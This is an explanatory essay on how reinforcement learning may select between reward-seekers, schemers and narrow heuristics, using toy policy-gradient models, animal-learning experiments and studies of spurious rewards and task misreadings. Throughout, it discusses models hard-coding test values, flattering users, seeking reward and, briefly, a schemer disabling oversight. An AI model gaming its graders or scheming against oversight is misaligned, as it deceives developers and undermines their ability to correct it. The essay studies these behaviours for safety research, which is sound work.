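Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the selection view into the *behavioral selection model* in 2025. They ask which cognitive patterns cause actions during training that lead to those same patterns influencing the deployed model.

A causal graph can show how a computation gains ground. If a model writes a lookup table to pass its tests, the graph would start with the cognitive pattern that led the model to write the table. The table makes the tests pass, which produces a high reward, and the update then strengthens the pattern. The strengthened pattern influences what the deployed model does, which can have further consequences, such as long-term power.

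A cognitive pattern can aim at any of these outcomes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses the term *fitness-seeker* for a pattern that aims at influence in deployment or at something shortly before it in the graph. Reward-seekers are the best-known example. A *schemer* aims at something that influence in deployment would make possible, so it pursues reward only as a means. A *kludge* is a collection of narrower motivations that aim at earlier outcomes, such as hard-coding the test values on one task and flattering the user on another.

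All three could write the Roman numeral lookup table. If each were well enough adapted to training, they would earn about the same reward on every training task but act differently in deployment. A schemer might try to disable oversight if that increased its long-term power, while a kludge would be unlikely to pursue a completely new strategy competently.

Since reward doesn't decide between these motivations, other properties must, which Redwood Research calls *implicit priors*. One of them is simplicity. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single goal that applies in every context, and training might strengthen such a goal in more situations than any narrow motivation. Regularization, which penalizes complicated or large parameter settings, might also favor a single goal.

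Another implicit prior might disfavor schemers. A schemer needs extra reasoning to check whether seeking reward is still the best route to its long-term goal. During training the answer is always yes, so the part that would make the model stop seeking reward is never used. Redwood Research suggests that this unused part might degrade, leaving a fitness-seeker.

These priors are guesses. A goal that takes few words to describe may need a complicated implementation in a network, and a model may start training with many of the narrow habits already in place. The policy gradient alone would not remove unused scheming, because it leaves the output weights of inactive computations unchanged. Removing it would require something else, such as weight decay (a steady shrinking of all parameters) or interference from updates to shared weights. The behavioral selection model also leaves out changes from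 an AI reflecting on its own motivations, or from AIs influencing one another after deployment.

### A race between strategies with equal rewards

A small calculation shows how much the starting point can matter when two strategies earn the same reward. Each attempt uses exactly one strategy, unlike in the earlier single-update example, where two computations influenced the same choice. The model writes a lookup table out of habit with probability 0.01 and after reasoning about the grader with probability 0.0001. Otherwise, it works honestly. Both kinds of lookup table earn 1, and honest work earns 0.2 on average because it often fails.

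Each strategy i has a logit η_i, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) derives the exact policy gradient for this setup, in which each logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where r_i is the reward of strategy i and r̄ is the average reward over all three strategies. At the start,

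$$\bar r = 0.01 \times 1 + 0.0001 \times 1 + 0.9899 \times 0.2 = 0.208$$

Both exploiting strategies therefore have an advantage of 0.792. The heuristic's logit grows at 0.01 × 0.792 = 0.0079, and the reward-targeting strategy's logit grows at 0.0001 × 0.792 = 0.000079. The heuristic's logit grows 100 times faster only because the model samples the heuristic 100 times as often.

*Replicator dynamics*, an equation from evolutionary biology, gives a different result. Each strategy's share grows in proportion to its current size and its advantage:

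$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Both exploits have the same advantage, so their shares grow by the same percentage and the heuristic stays 100 times as common. Under the softmax policy gradient, a common strategy's logit moves further, and a given change in a strategy's logit also changes its probability more when the strategy is already common (as long as it isn't close to certain).

The table compares the two rules at equal stages of the decline of honest work.

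| Share of honest work | Heuristic (policy gradient) | Reward-targeting (policy gradient) | Heuristic (replicator) | Reward-targeting (replicator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9899 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.4995 | 0.0005 | 0.4950 | 0.0050 |
| 0.01 | 0.9899 | 0.0001 | 0.9802 | 0.0098 |

Under the policy gradient, the heuristic starts out 100 times as common as reward-targeting, then becomes about 980 times as common, and later about 9,750 times. Reward-targeting becomes more common for a while because honest work is declining, but its logit rises by only about 0.01 over the whole run. Once nearly every attempt earns a reward of 1, neither exploit has much advantage and learning almost stops.

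*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that when several strategies share the highest reward and at least one other earns less, any initial lead among the best ones keeps growing, and every strategy with a lower reward eventually disappears. So in this model the critics are right that training selects for reward, and TurnTrout is right that the starting point matters, because it determines which of the equally rewarded strategies gains on the others.

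A head start can also keep a worse strategy ahead for a long time. If the heuristic competed only with honest work, it would need about 68 units of training time to go from a probability of 0.01 to one half. The reward-targeting strategy, also competing only with honest work but starting from 0.0001, would need about 6,260. Geodesic simulated a model that could solve 80% of its tasks faithfully and also had a hack that always worked. When the hack started out rare enough, the model first learned the faithful solution, then switched to the hack with enough further training.

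Small differences in reward could also decide which motivation prevails in some cases. Geodesic suggests that a scheming motivation might earn slightly less reward than a sincere one that leads to the same behavior, because a schemer has some chance of defecting during training. The sincere motivation could then overtake the scheming one, even if it started out much weaker.

The same equations apply when the strategies are hidden cognitive patterns instead of visible actions. Geodesic gave one model an aligned pattern and a misaligned pattern that produced the same behavior in training but different behavior elsewhere, along with an ineffective pattern that usually failed. Runs that began with different proportions of the aligned and misaligned patterns had identical training curves, but the proportions determined how the model behaved outside training. Only the run that began with more of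 the aligned pattern generalized well.

Real training also uses a limited number of samples. In groups of eight attempts, about one group in 13 would contain the heuristic at the start, but only about one in 1,250 would contain the reward-targeting strategy, so a short run might never sample it. Geodesic's simulations with sampled updates often ended with different strategies even when they began from the same probabilities, because whichever strategy appeared first got ahead. Large groups and small learning rates reduced this variation.

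Barzdukas and colleagues also showed that reinforcement learning can select between policies in an actual language model. They finetuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model, to answer as "Alice" or "Bob" about equally often. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers on 480 prompts labelled A. Across five random seeds, the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labelled A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on those labelled B, although the two sets contained the same questions.

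This supports the claim that training can change which existing policy a model uses without removing its knowledge. It doesn't test how two similarly rewarded policies compete, because Bob received no reward on the training questions. The researchers also built the two policies to be separate, whereas the computations in an ordinary model share many weights.

The optimizer makes it even less certain that a large early lead would grow as it does in the softmax model. With exact gradients, Adam's first step would move both logits equally, which would keep the ratio between the two strategies at 100, as under replicator dynamics. A language model also has no separate logit for each strategy. Its strategies share parameters, so an update that strengthens one may strengthen or weaken another.

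### How a rare strategy can overtake a common one

Shared parameters could help a reward-targeting strategy catch up. A habit of copying the expected values into a lookup table may work only for one kind of coding task, while the thought that a grader will score the answer could be useful on almost any task. If both start in the same proportions as before in every environment, but all environments share one logit for the reward-targeting strategy, then training in each environment adds to that strategy's growth.

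With N environments that each have their own heuristic, the growth rates are

$$\frac{d\eta_h}{dt} = p_h(1-\bar r), \qquad \frac{d\eta_r}{dt} = N\,p_r(1-\bar r)$$

where h stands for the heuristic in one environment and r for the shared reward-targeting strategy. The two rates are equal when N = p_h/p_r, which is 100 with the starting probabilities above. With exactly 100 environments, the heuristics stay 100 times as common throughout. With fewer they pull ahead, and with more the reward-targeting strategy eventually wins. With 1,000 environments, by the time honest work has fallen to half of all attempts, reward-targeting accounts for about 49% of them and the heuristic for less than 1%.

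If the reward-targeting strategy started out ten times rarer, it would need ten times as many environments to overtake the heuristics. This calculation assumes that the strategy transfers perfectly to every environment and the heuristics do not transfer at all.

*Physics of RL* (2026), a post proposing "toy scaling laws" for the emergence of reward-seeking, relaxes both assumptions. It sorts each attempt into one of two groups, depending on whether the model reasons about reward and acts on that reasoning. The expected reward in environment e is then

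$$R_e = p_e\,s_e + (1-p_e)\,l_e$$

where p_e is the probability of reward-seeking, s_e is the average reward when the model seeks reward, and l_e is the average reward when it doesn't. The post calls s_e the reward-seeking skill and l_e the local skill. In the lookup-table example, the reward-seeking skill starts at 1 and the local skill at 0.208. As the heuristic spreads, the local skill rises and the gap closes.

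In this setup, each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it, and either can eventually reach a perfect score. *Learnability* is how quickly a skill improves for a given amount of use. Learning in one environment can carry over to others, separately for each skill and for the tendency to think about reward. The post assumes that getting better at one skill does not improve the other, and that training covers all environments at once.

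In a single environment, reward-seeking can beat the local skill in two ways. It can earn more from the start, as long as the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or it can start level and soon earn more by improving faster. A model that reasons about its grader might find new exploits faster than one that has to discover each by chance, though the post treats this as a possibility to be measured.

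Faster discovery would matter most when an old exploit stops working. Suppose the heuristic has reached a probability of 0.99, with honest work at 0.0099 and reward-targeting at 0.0001, and the developers then hide the tests. The heuristic then earns nothing, honest work earns 0.2, and the reward-targeting strategy finds another exploit and earns 1. Honest work would still gain probability about 20 times as fast at first, because it earns a fifth as much but is 99 times as common. Reward-targeting would win only if training continued long enough, or if it also gained from other environments.

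In the *Physics of RL* model, adding identical environments has the same effect as raising the learnabilities in a single environment. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage and transfers well, while local skills hardly transfer, reward-seeking takes over above a critical number of environments. That number is larger when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

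The post then simulates up to 10,000 environments that differ in their starting skills and in their similarity to one another. Greater diversity still leads to more reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the direct skills. The critical numbers mean little, because the post adjusted the distances between environments to get comparable results from different simulations.

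The post calls several of its assumptions strong and unrealistic, including the strict division of attempts into two groups and the absence of transfer between the two skills. It suggests testing its theoretical model on language models whose skill gaps researchers have set in advance, training them first on single environments and then on combinations. Until someone does this, the link between diverse training and reward-seeking is a hypothesis. EleutherAI's finding that hacking spreads more readily in some model families also suggests that a single critical number is unlikely to apply to all models.

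Commenters on *Physics of RL* raise other problems. One wants its model to include how hard a skill is to learn, since reasoning about reward may not be worth learning if it works only by drawing on local skills that the trained model needs anyway. Another argues that motivations specific to one context might make the best strategies there easier to notice and learn. One commenter also points out that broad usefulness is not unique to reward-seeking, since arithmetic helps on many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

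A test-passing goal could also apply in every coding environment that uses tests, so adding more of those environments would strengthen it and reward-targeting equally. Diversity would favor reward-targeting over the test-passing goal only if training included tasks with other kinds of graders, such as essays scored by a judge model, where passing tests earns no reward.

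## Superstition, habit and goals in animal learning and in policy-gradient training

Psychologists argued about what reward strengthens long before anyone trained a language model, and they faced much the same difficulty. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so out of habit or because it expects the food, and the behavior can look the same in both cases.

Around the end of the nineteenth century, Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by working a simple mechanism. The cats first escaped largely by accident, and over many trials they got out faster. Thorndike's *law of effect* holds that when something satisfying follows a response, the connection between the situation and that response grows stronger. The animal learns a link from stimulus to response, not the result that strengthened it. This link is similar to a local heuristic in a language model.

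Clark Hull turned this stimulus-response view into a system of equations in the 1940s. He advised psychologists to think of an animal as a self-maintaining robot so that they would not read human purposes into it (quoted in Goodman, 2021, *Place vs. Response Learning*). In Hull's theory, food strengthens the link between a tone and a lever press because eating reduces hunger. After enough repetitions, the tone can trigger the press even in an animal that is barely hungry. Edward Tolman held instead that animals learn how the things around them are related, form expectations, and use those expectations to get to food.

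A policy-gradient update resembles Thorndike's law of effect, since the reward only scales the gradient and is then discarded. It doesn't follow that every trained model acts only from habit. A language model's "response" can include written reasoning about the grader, and the update strengthens that reasoning along with everything else in the sample. We therefore can't tell from the law alone whether a strengthened response contains a purpose.

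### Pigeons fed by a clock

If food strengthens whatever behavior comes just before it, it should do so even when the behavior didn't produce the food. Skinner tested this in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) with eight pigeons kept at 75% of their normal weight. For a few minutes each day, a clock swung a food hopper into each bird's cage at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, and left it there for five seconds, regardless of what the bird did.

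Six of the eight birds developed responses so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made pecking movements toward the floor without touching it. Skinner had not seen any of these responses to a noticeable degree before the feedings began.

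Skinner's explanation was a feedback loop. The bird happens to be doing something when the food hopper appears, so it does that more often, which makes it more likely to be doing it when the hopper next appears. One pigeon, fed once a minute, came to hop from its right foot to its left. After Skinner stopped the feedings, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. When he resumed them, the hopping returned within a few feedings. He extinguished the hopping again and resumed the feedings, but this time the bird began walking around the cage and never went back to hopping.

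On this account, chance determines which behavior becomes dominant, as in Geodesic's simulations, where the strategy that appeared first in the samples tended to get ahead.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded the birds' behavior second by second. Four pigeons received food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging about 8 seconds. An observer logged 16 kinds of behavior over dozens of daily sessions of 64 feedings each.

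The birds' behavior settled into two parts. Soon after eating, they turned in quarter circles, flapped their wings or pecked the floor, and these activities varied from bird to bird. The activities rarely coincided with food, so accidental reinforcement explains them poorly. Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that some of Skinner's superstitions were of this kind. Later in the interval, the birds switched to what Staddon and Simmelhag called the terminal response and kept it up until the food came. All four birds eventually had the same terminal response, pecking at the wall around the feeder.

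The main problem for Skinner's account was how pecking took over. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, and they were most often doing this when food arrived. By the law of effect, the behavior should have grown stronger. Instead, it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, without having pecked before. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, says the result directly contradicts Skinner's explanation.

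Pigeons peck at food, so they may come to peck whenever they anticipate it. Staddon and Simmelhag thought this described most of their birds but not every case, partly because one bird kept its head in the feeder as its terminal response until they changed the schedule. They proposed that one set of principles determines which behaviors an animal produces in a situation, before any reinforcement, and that reinforcement then eliminates some of those behaviors. When they made food depend on pecking a key, the birds' pattern hardly changed. The requirement may have done little more than determine where the birds pecked.

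Timberlake and Lucas (1985) later tested the two explanations against each other. When the hopper was in the floor at the center of a large chamber, pigeons circled, much as they do when foraging on the ground, and did not peck at the wall. That suggests the "superstitions" were pieces of the species' ordinary feeding behavior. Skinner was not persuaded. He wrote in *Upon Further Reflection*, in a passage reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, that he had repeated his demonstration many times, often in front of lecture audiences.

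Staddon and Simmelhag's results show that a behavior can become dominant after reward even if it did not precede the reward. But four birds are too few to rule out accidental reinforcement, and Staddon and Simmelhag conceded that other laboratories had seen odd responses persist for long periods.

### Two solutions to one maze

A rat that reliably finds food in a maze may have learned either to turn right or to go to a certain place. Tolman and his colleagues separated the two possibilities in 1946 with a plus-shaped maze, releasing rats from either the north or the south arm. In one version, the food was always in the same arm, so a rat had to turn right from one start and left from the other. In the other version, the food moved so that a right turn always led to it.

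The rats learned to go to a fixed place much faster than they learned to make a fixed turn. Tolman's group concluded that rats can acquire both dispositions, but that heading for a place is simpler and more primitive.

Blodgett and McCutchan soon got the opposite result with a different test. They always started the rats from one arm and put food in another, so either solution worked and produced the same behavior. The only landmark was a reflective disc outside the maze. For one test trial they moved the disc to the other side of the room, and most rats ignored it and made their usual turn. Goodman points out that this test was also imperfect, because running toward a single disc could itself be a simple stimulus-response habit. Later experimenters surrounded the maze with many objects and released the rat from the opposite arm for the test trial.

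About a decade of such experiments produced mixed results, and the psychologist Frank Restle concluded that rats are by nature neither place learners nor response learners. Many visible landmarks favor place learning, while bare surroundings, stress and long training favor the fixed turn. EleutherAI found that hacking spreads differently in different model families, which fits the pattern that both the training situation and the learner matter.

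The test trial shows which solution controls the rat's behavior, but the rat could also have learned another solution that the trial doesn't detect. Packard and McGaugh (1996) looked for one in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*. They gave rats four trials a day for 14 days, always with the same start and baited arm, and held a test trial from the opposite start on days 8 and 16. Three minutes before each test, they injected either salt water or lidocaine, a local anesthetic that temporarily silences brain tissue. One group received lidocaine in the hippocampus and another in the caudate nucleus, a region deeper in the brain.

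| Injection before the test | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Went to the place | Made the usual turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Made the usual turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Went to the place | Went to the place |

By day 16, untreated rats were turning by habit. Rats with the same training went to the right place when their caudate was silenced, so the earlier place solution had survived alongside the habit. The comparison is between groups, but each rat in the caudate group must have retained the place solution to use it on day 16.

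Long training left the rats with more than a turning habit, but this could not be seen by watching only the untreated rats on day 16. Watching a language model that now writes lookup tables automatically could be misleading in the same way. If the model first found them by reasoning about the grader, that reasoning may still be available and could take over again if the habit fails.

### Making the reward worthless

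A rat might head for the window out of habit, without expecting anything there, so its movement alone doesn't show that it has a goal. To test whether an animal acts to get a particular outcome, experimenters use *outcome devaluation*, in which they make the outcome undesirable after training and see whether the action stops.

Adams and Dickinson introduced the test in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. For one group, they then paired eating the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. A comparison group received the pellets and the injections at separate times. Once the first group had stopped eating the pellets, both groups got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

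The design depends on leaving out the pellets. If pressing still produced pellets that now disgusted the rat, the rat might stop because each press had a bad result, which the law of effect can explain. Without pellets, the rat has no new experience of pressing to learn from. It can press less only by combining two things it already knows: that the lever gives pellets and that the pellets are bad. The rats did press less, so they had learned more than a link from the lever to pressing.

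In 1982 Adams reported that this sensitivity shrinks with overtraining. Rats trained for much longer kept pressing after devaluation, as though the action no longer depended on the outcome. This was the standard account of habit formation for many years. By analogy, long reinforcement learning training might turn reasoning about reward into a reflex.

The evidence for the prediction is weaker than the standard picture suggests. In people, an early study by Tricomi and colleagues found more habitual responding after overtraining, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits experimentally. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) used a different test, in which responding begins to prevent the reward, and found no habit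 after three days of overtraining in any of three preregistered experiments. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found no effect of repetition on the test, although people who had practiced more described their responses as more automatic. It suggests that weeks or months of practice may be necessary, and notes that even in animals the overtraining effect does not always replicate.

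Researchers disagree about why the human experiments fail. One proposal is that people respond about as habitually as they ever will after very little training, so more training cannot make them more habitual. *The evaluation of devaluation* attributes the failures to the devaluation procedure. Experimenters usually devalue a snack by having people eat it until they are full, but they cannot force anyone to eat, and some participants are unsure what the task is for. Someone who still wants the snack a little, or thinks the experimenter wants them to continue, will keep responding and seem to be acting out of habit. The experiment used money instead of food to avoid these problems and again found no difference between short and long training.

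When a devaluation procedure fails to make an outcome less valuable to an animal, the animal's continued responding is easy to mistake for a habit. Experiments on language models carry the same risk. If a model keeps writing lookup tables after researchers tell it that the tests no longer count, it may be using a local heuristic, or it may still predict that passing the tests will be rewarded.

### Blocking

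In the 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin discovered *blocking*, in which having already learned one cue for an event keeps an animal from learning much about a second. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes the usual design. An animal first learns that cue A, perhaps a tone, comes before a significant event such as food or a shock. The experimenter then presents A together with a new cue, B, followed by the same event. The animal typically learns very little about B, even though B is paired with the event as often as any well-learned cue.

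Occurring together is therefore not enough. The usual explanation is that animals learn from *prediction error*, the difference between what happens and what they expected, and A has already removed the surprise. Rescorla and Wagner expressed this in an equation that *How common is a common error term?* gives as

$$\Delta V = \alpha\,\beta\,\big(\lambda - \textstyle\sum V\big)$$

V is the strength of the association between a cue and the event, and λ is the maximum strength that the event can support. The learning rate α depends on the cue, and β depends on the event. The sum runs over all the cues present, so they share a single error. Suppose that λ is 1, αβ is 0.2, and a new cue B is presented together with cue A. If A has already reached a strength of 0.99, B gains only 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 on its first trial. If A had no strength, B would gain 0.2.

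The single-update example of the lookup table has a similar shared term. One rewarded exploit changed each pathway's weight by αA(1 − p)a, where a is the pathway's activity, A is the advantage and p is the probability of the exploit. The activity corresponds to the cue's own learning rate. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* notes that Rescorla and Wagner used such rates to explain why conspicuous cues gain more than faint ones. Similarly, the more active heuristic gained more than the weakly active reward-targeting computation. The factor (1 − p) corresponds to the shared error. If a heuristic already produces the exploit with probability 0.99, a second pathway with full activity gains 0.01 from a rewarded exploit. If the heuristic had no weight, p would be 0.018 and the second pathway would gain 0.982.

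The resemblance is only partial, because a model has to sample the exploit before the update can reward it. Suppose that the exploit earns 1 and everything else earns 0. With probability p the model samples the exploit, and the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the second pathway's weight is (1 − p)a. Otherwise that gradient is −pa. Weighting each by its reward minus the average reward p gives the average update:

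$$p\,(1-p)\cdot(1-p)\,a \;+\; (1-p)\,(0-p)\cdot(-p)\,a \;=\; p\,(1-p)\,a$$

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) in a large group, so its average update is √(p(1 − p)) times the activity. The table shows how much a second pathway with an activity of 1 can learn, leaving out the learning rate.

| Strength of the first cue or pathway | Rescorla–Wagner error | One sampled exploit, 1 − p | Average policy gradient, p(1 − p) | Average GRPO update, large group |
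|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (V = 0, or p = 0.018) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.13 |
| Half (V = 0.5, or p = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Nearly complete (V = 0.99, or p = 0.99) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.10 |

A nearly certain heuristic blocks a second pathway from learning, though dividing by the standard deviation makes the block about ten times weaker. A heuristic of intermediate strength speeds up that learning. At p = 0.5, the second pathway's weight grows about 14 times as fast under the ordinary policy gradient as it would with no heuristic, because the heuristic supplies the rewarded samples in which the second pathway is also active. In this toy model, then, a habit of writing lookup tables helps a reward-targeting computation develop while the habit is half-formed, but blocks it once the habit is fully formed. The block lasts only while the heuristic works, so the reward-targeting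 computation can learn again on prompts without the heuristic's cue, where p is low.

Blocking is less well established than its place in textbooks implies. Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to reproduce it. Soto questioned their methods and reasoning, and Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, argued that features such as how noticeable the cues were may explain the failures. The factor (1 − p), by contrast, follows from calculus and holds for any softmax or logistic choice, regardless of the results in animals.

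### Credit for tokens that did not help

When a model writes a lookup table that passes the tests, training reinforces a pointless comment above the function along with the code, because the same advantage multiplies the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the sample. This is a clear case of Skinner's principle, since the comment is reinforced only for appearing in a rewarded sample.

Comparing samples with each other cancels this credit on average, but in a finite run some remains by chance. Suppose the model writes the comment half the time, the advantage is +1 or −1 at random, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each update then moves the comment's logit up or down by 0.05. After 100 updates, the typical net movement is 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, which moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.62 or 0.38. Averaging each update over many samples reduces this drift.

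Skinner's procedure would teach a model trained with GRPO nothing. If each interval between feedings counts as one attempt, every attempt gets the same food, so every advantage is zero and no parameter changes. REINFORCE without a baseline would make each behavior more likely whenever the model sampled it, much as Skinner imagined for his birds, and whichever behavior the model sampled first might gain a lead by chance. A group-based method can become superstitious only if some attempts in a group get higher rewards than others by chance.

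### Rewards by coin toss

Shao and colleagues created that situation in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by randomly rewarding a model's answers to mathematics problems. A random reward doesn't depend on the answer, so the exact policy gradient is zero on average for every token. Yet one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points of accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders.

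One explanation is clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on how far one batch of samples can move the policy. With a limit of 20%, bad rewards stop lowering a token's probability once it falls below 80% of its value at sampling, though good rewards can still raise it. Good rewards stop raising the probability once it passes 120% of that value, though bad rewards can still lower it. For a rare token these two effects roughly cancel. But a token that started at 0.9 can't reach 120% of that, because no probability exceeds 1, so only the first effect applies, and it favors increases. When each batch is used for several updates, tokens that were already very likely therefore become more likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to reason in the style of computer code, and on this explanation clipping amplified that tendency, which happened to help.

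If this is right, the algorithm's asymmetry made the model do more of something it already did, and the coin tosses did not affect which behavior that was. Similarly, in Staddon and Simmelhag's experiment, free food brought out a pigeon's tendency to peck.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes that the gains came from memorized test problems instead. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. This suggests that Qwen had seen the problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* therefore repeated the training on RandomCalculation, a new set of arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random and incorrect rewards made training unstable, and inverting the correct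 rewards made performance collapse quickly.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to give the first mechanistic explanation of this process. It identifies particular layers, which it calls the Functional Anchor and the Structural Adapters, and describes training as switching the model from reasoning to recall of memorized material. In the code-reasoning account, training strengthens a way of reasoning, while in the contamination account it strengthens a way of looking up answers. Both accounts predict similar curves on MATH-500, so a rising score could not distinguish them, just as a lookup table that passes the tests does not show why the model wrote it. An uncontaminated set of problems was a better test because remembered answers are useless on it.

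Neither account has settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, or how widely the policy spreads probability over possible outputs. Lower entropy makes a model more consistent but can trap it in a mediocre solution. The paper finds no overlap between its training datasets and the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, so it considers its own training data uncontaminated, which is a narrower claim than saying the benchmark is clean.

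Evidence from other model families is mixed too. In the original experiments, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little with random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent set of competition problems. But *Checking the Checkers* also cites gains in models outside the Qwen family, and an argument that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal and that the effect depends instead on how strong the model already is.

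*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. In one condition, an instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning came before the random tokens. In the other, the model saw only the random tokens. After 500 training steps, mathematics accuracy differed sharply between the two conditions, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper argues that the instruction alone can prompt useful problem-solving habits, which some of the random updates then strengthen. Two versions of a model also changed by different amounts when trained on identical outputs with identical random rewards, so the starting state itself affected the result.

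These experiments concern correct mathematics, but they bear on exploits in two ways. First, a model's existing tendencies affect whether it finds an exploit. *Checking the Checkers* cites work in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after priming, while Qwen models of similar size did not. Second, random rewards can make a favored style more common, so if remarks about tests and graders become more common during reinforcement learning, that alone does not show that the remarks earned reward. Showing that requires a comparison run in which the rewards carry no information.

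### How far the comparison goes

Animal learning and policy-gradient training are most alike in how reward selects behavior. In both, reward acts on behavior the learner already produces, several internal computations can earn it equally well, and a test outside the training situation can show which one controls the behavior. They are much less alike in how the learner finds out about reward.

A rat tastes its pellet, so it can remember the taste, expect it, and later learn that the pellet makes it ill. In the usual setup, a language model never observes its reward, which is a number that multiplies a gradient after the output is finished. Anything the model represents about reward has to come from its training texts, the prompt, or signs it reads while working, such as a test report. A rat learns what its lever produces by pressing it, whereas a model may already be able to describe graders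 in detail when reinforcement learning begins.

Animals also persist in behavior that policy gradients would weaken. Williams and Williams found in 1969 that pigeons kept pecking a lighted key even when each peck turned off the light and cancelled the food that would have followed. Under a policy gradient, a response that reliably lowers the reward has a negative advantage, so updates make it rarer on average. Such a response could survive in a language model if other tasks reward it and share weights with this one, but the pigeons persisted for a different reason, their tendency to peck at whatever signals food.

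The shift from goal-directed behavior to habit is the hardest part of the comparison to apply to language models. Packard and McGaugh's rats were already going to the right place by day 8, and the turning habit took control later. If both solutions had fed a single logit, as in the lookup-table example, a reliable place solution would have blocked most learning of the habit. The hippocampus and caudate nucleus evidently did not share their learning in that way. A language model has no known division of this kind, and its computations all pass through shared layers to the same output probabilities. Reinforcement learning might still turn deliberate exploits into automatic ones, for example if training penalizes long reasoning, but the rat results give no particular reason to expect it.

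## Exploits that come from misreading the task

Unlike a rat in a maze, a language model is given its task in words, so it can misunderstand what it was asked to do. The task often comes with tests or a scoring script, which are further evidence of what the user wants. If the model misinterprets any of this, it can produce an exploit while sincerely trying to follow the instructions.

### How an honest reading earns reward

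The simplest exploits of this kind arise when an instruction leaves something open. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) let models play text games with access to a small file system containing planted opportunities to cheat. For the word-guessing game Wordle, the prompt gives the rules but does not forbid reading other files, one of which contains the answer. Opening that file counts as a hack, though a model might reasonably think this was allowed.

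A model can also mistake what is checked for the whole task. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. One model estimated that the primes must lie near 200,162 and tested nearby numbers until it found them. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem was meant to test number theory, but the model did answer the question. When they instructed models to avoid such shortcuts and allowed them to abstain, accuracy on a hard set of mathematics problems fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and abstentions rose from 0% to 27.3%.

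Tests can contradict the written task. Suppose the description of the Roman numeral converter asks for standard numerals, but one test expects IIII for 4. A programmer might guess that the user wants the clock-face style and forgot to say so. If the test is wrong, code that returns IIII is an exploit that came from an honest guess.

Models often guess what an instruction means without telling the user. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five cases in which the verb in an instruction had more than one meaning, and none of the models pointed this out. Misreadings also cause many failures that earn no reward. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that agents succeeded more consistently on computer tasks when the instructions stated what counted as success.

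### What the reward then strengthens

A policy-gradient update affects other situations to the extent that the same computations are active there, so the effect of rewarding a misreading depends on how general the misreading is. For example, a belief that this user wants clock-face numerals comes mostly from one prompt, so rewarding it should make little difference outside similar prompts.

A general reading such as "the tests are the task" is active on every coding problem with visible tests, so many more updates can reinforce it than a narrow one. It is close to a goal of passing tests, except that a model that sincerely misread the task would drop the reading on learning that the user wanted something else. If no training prompt contains such a correction, no update rewards the model for responding to one, and the difference could fade.

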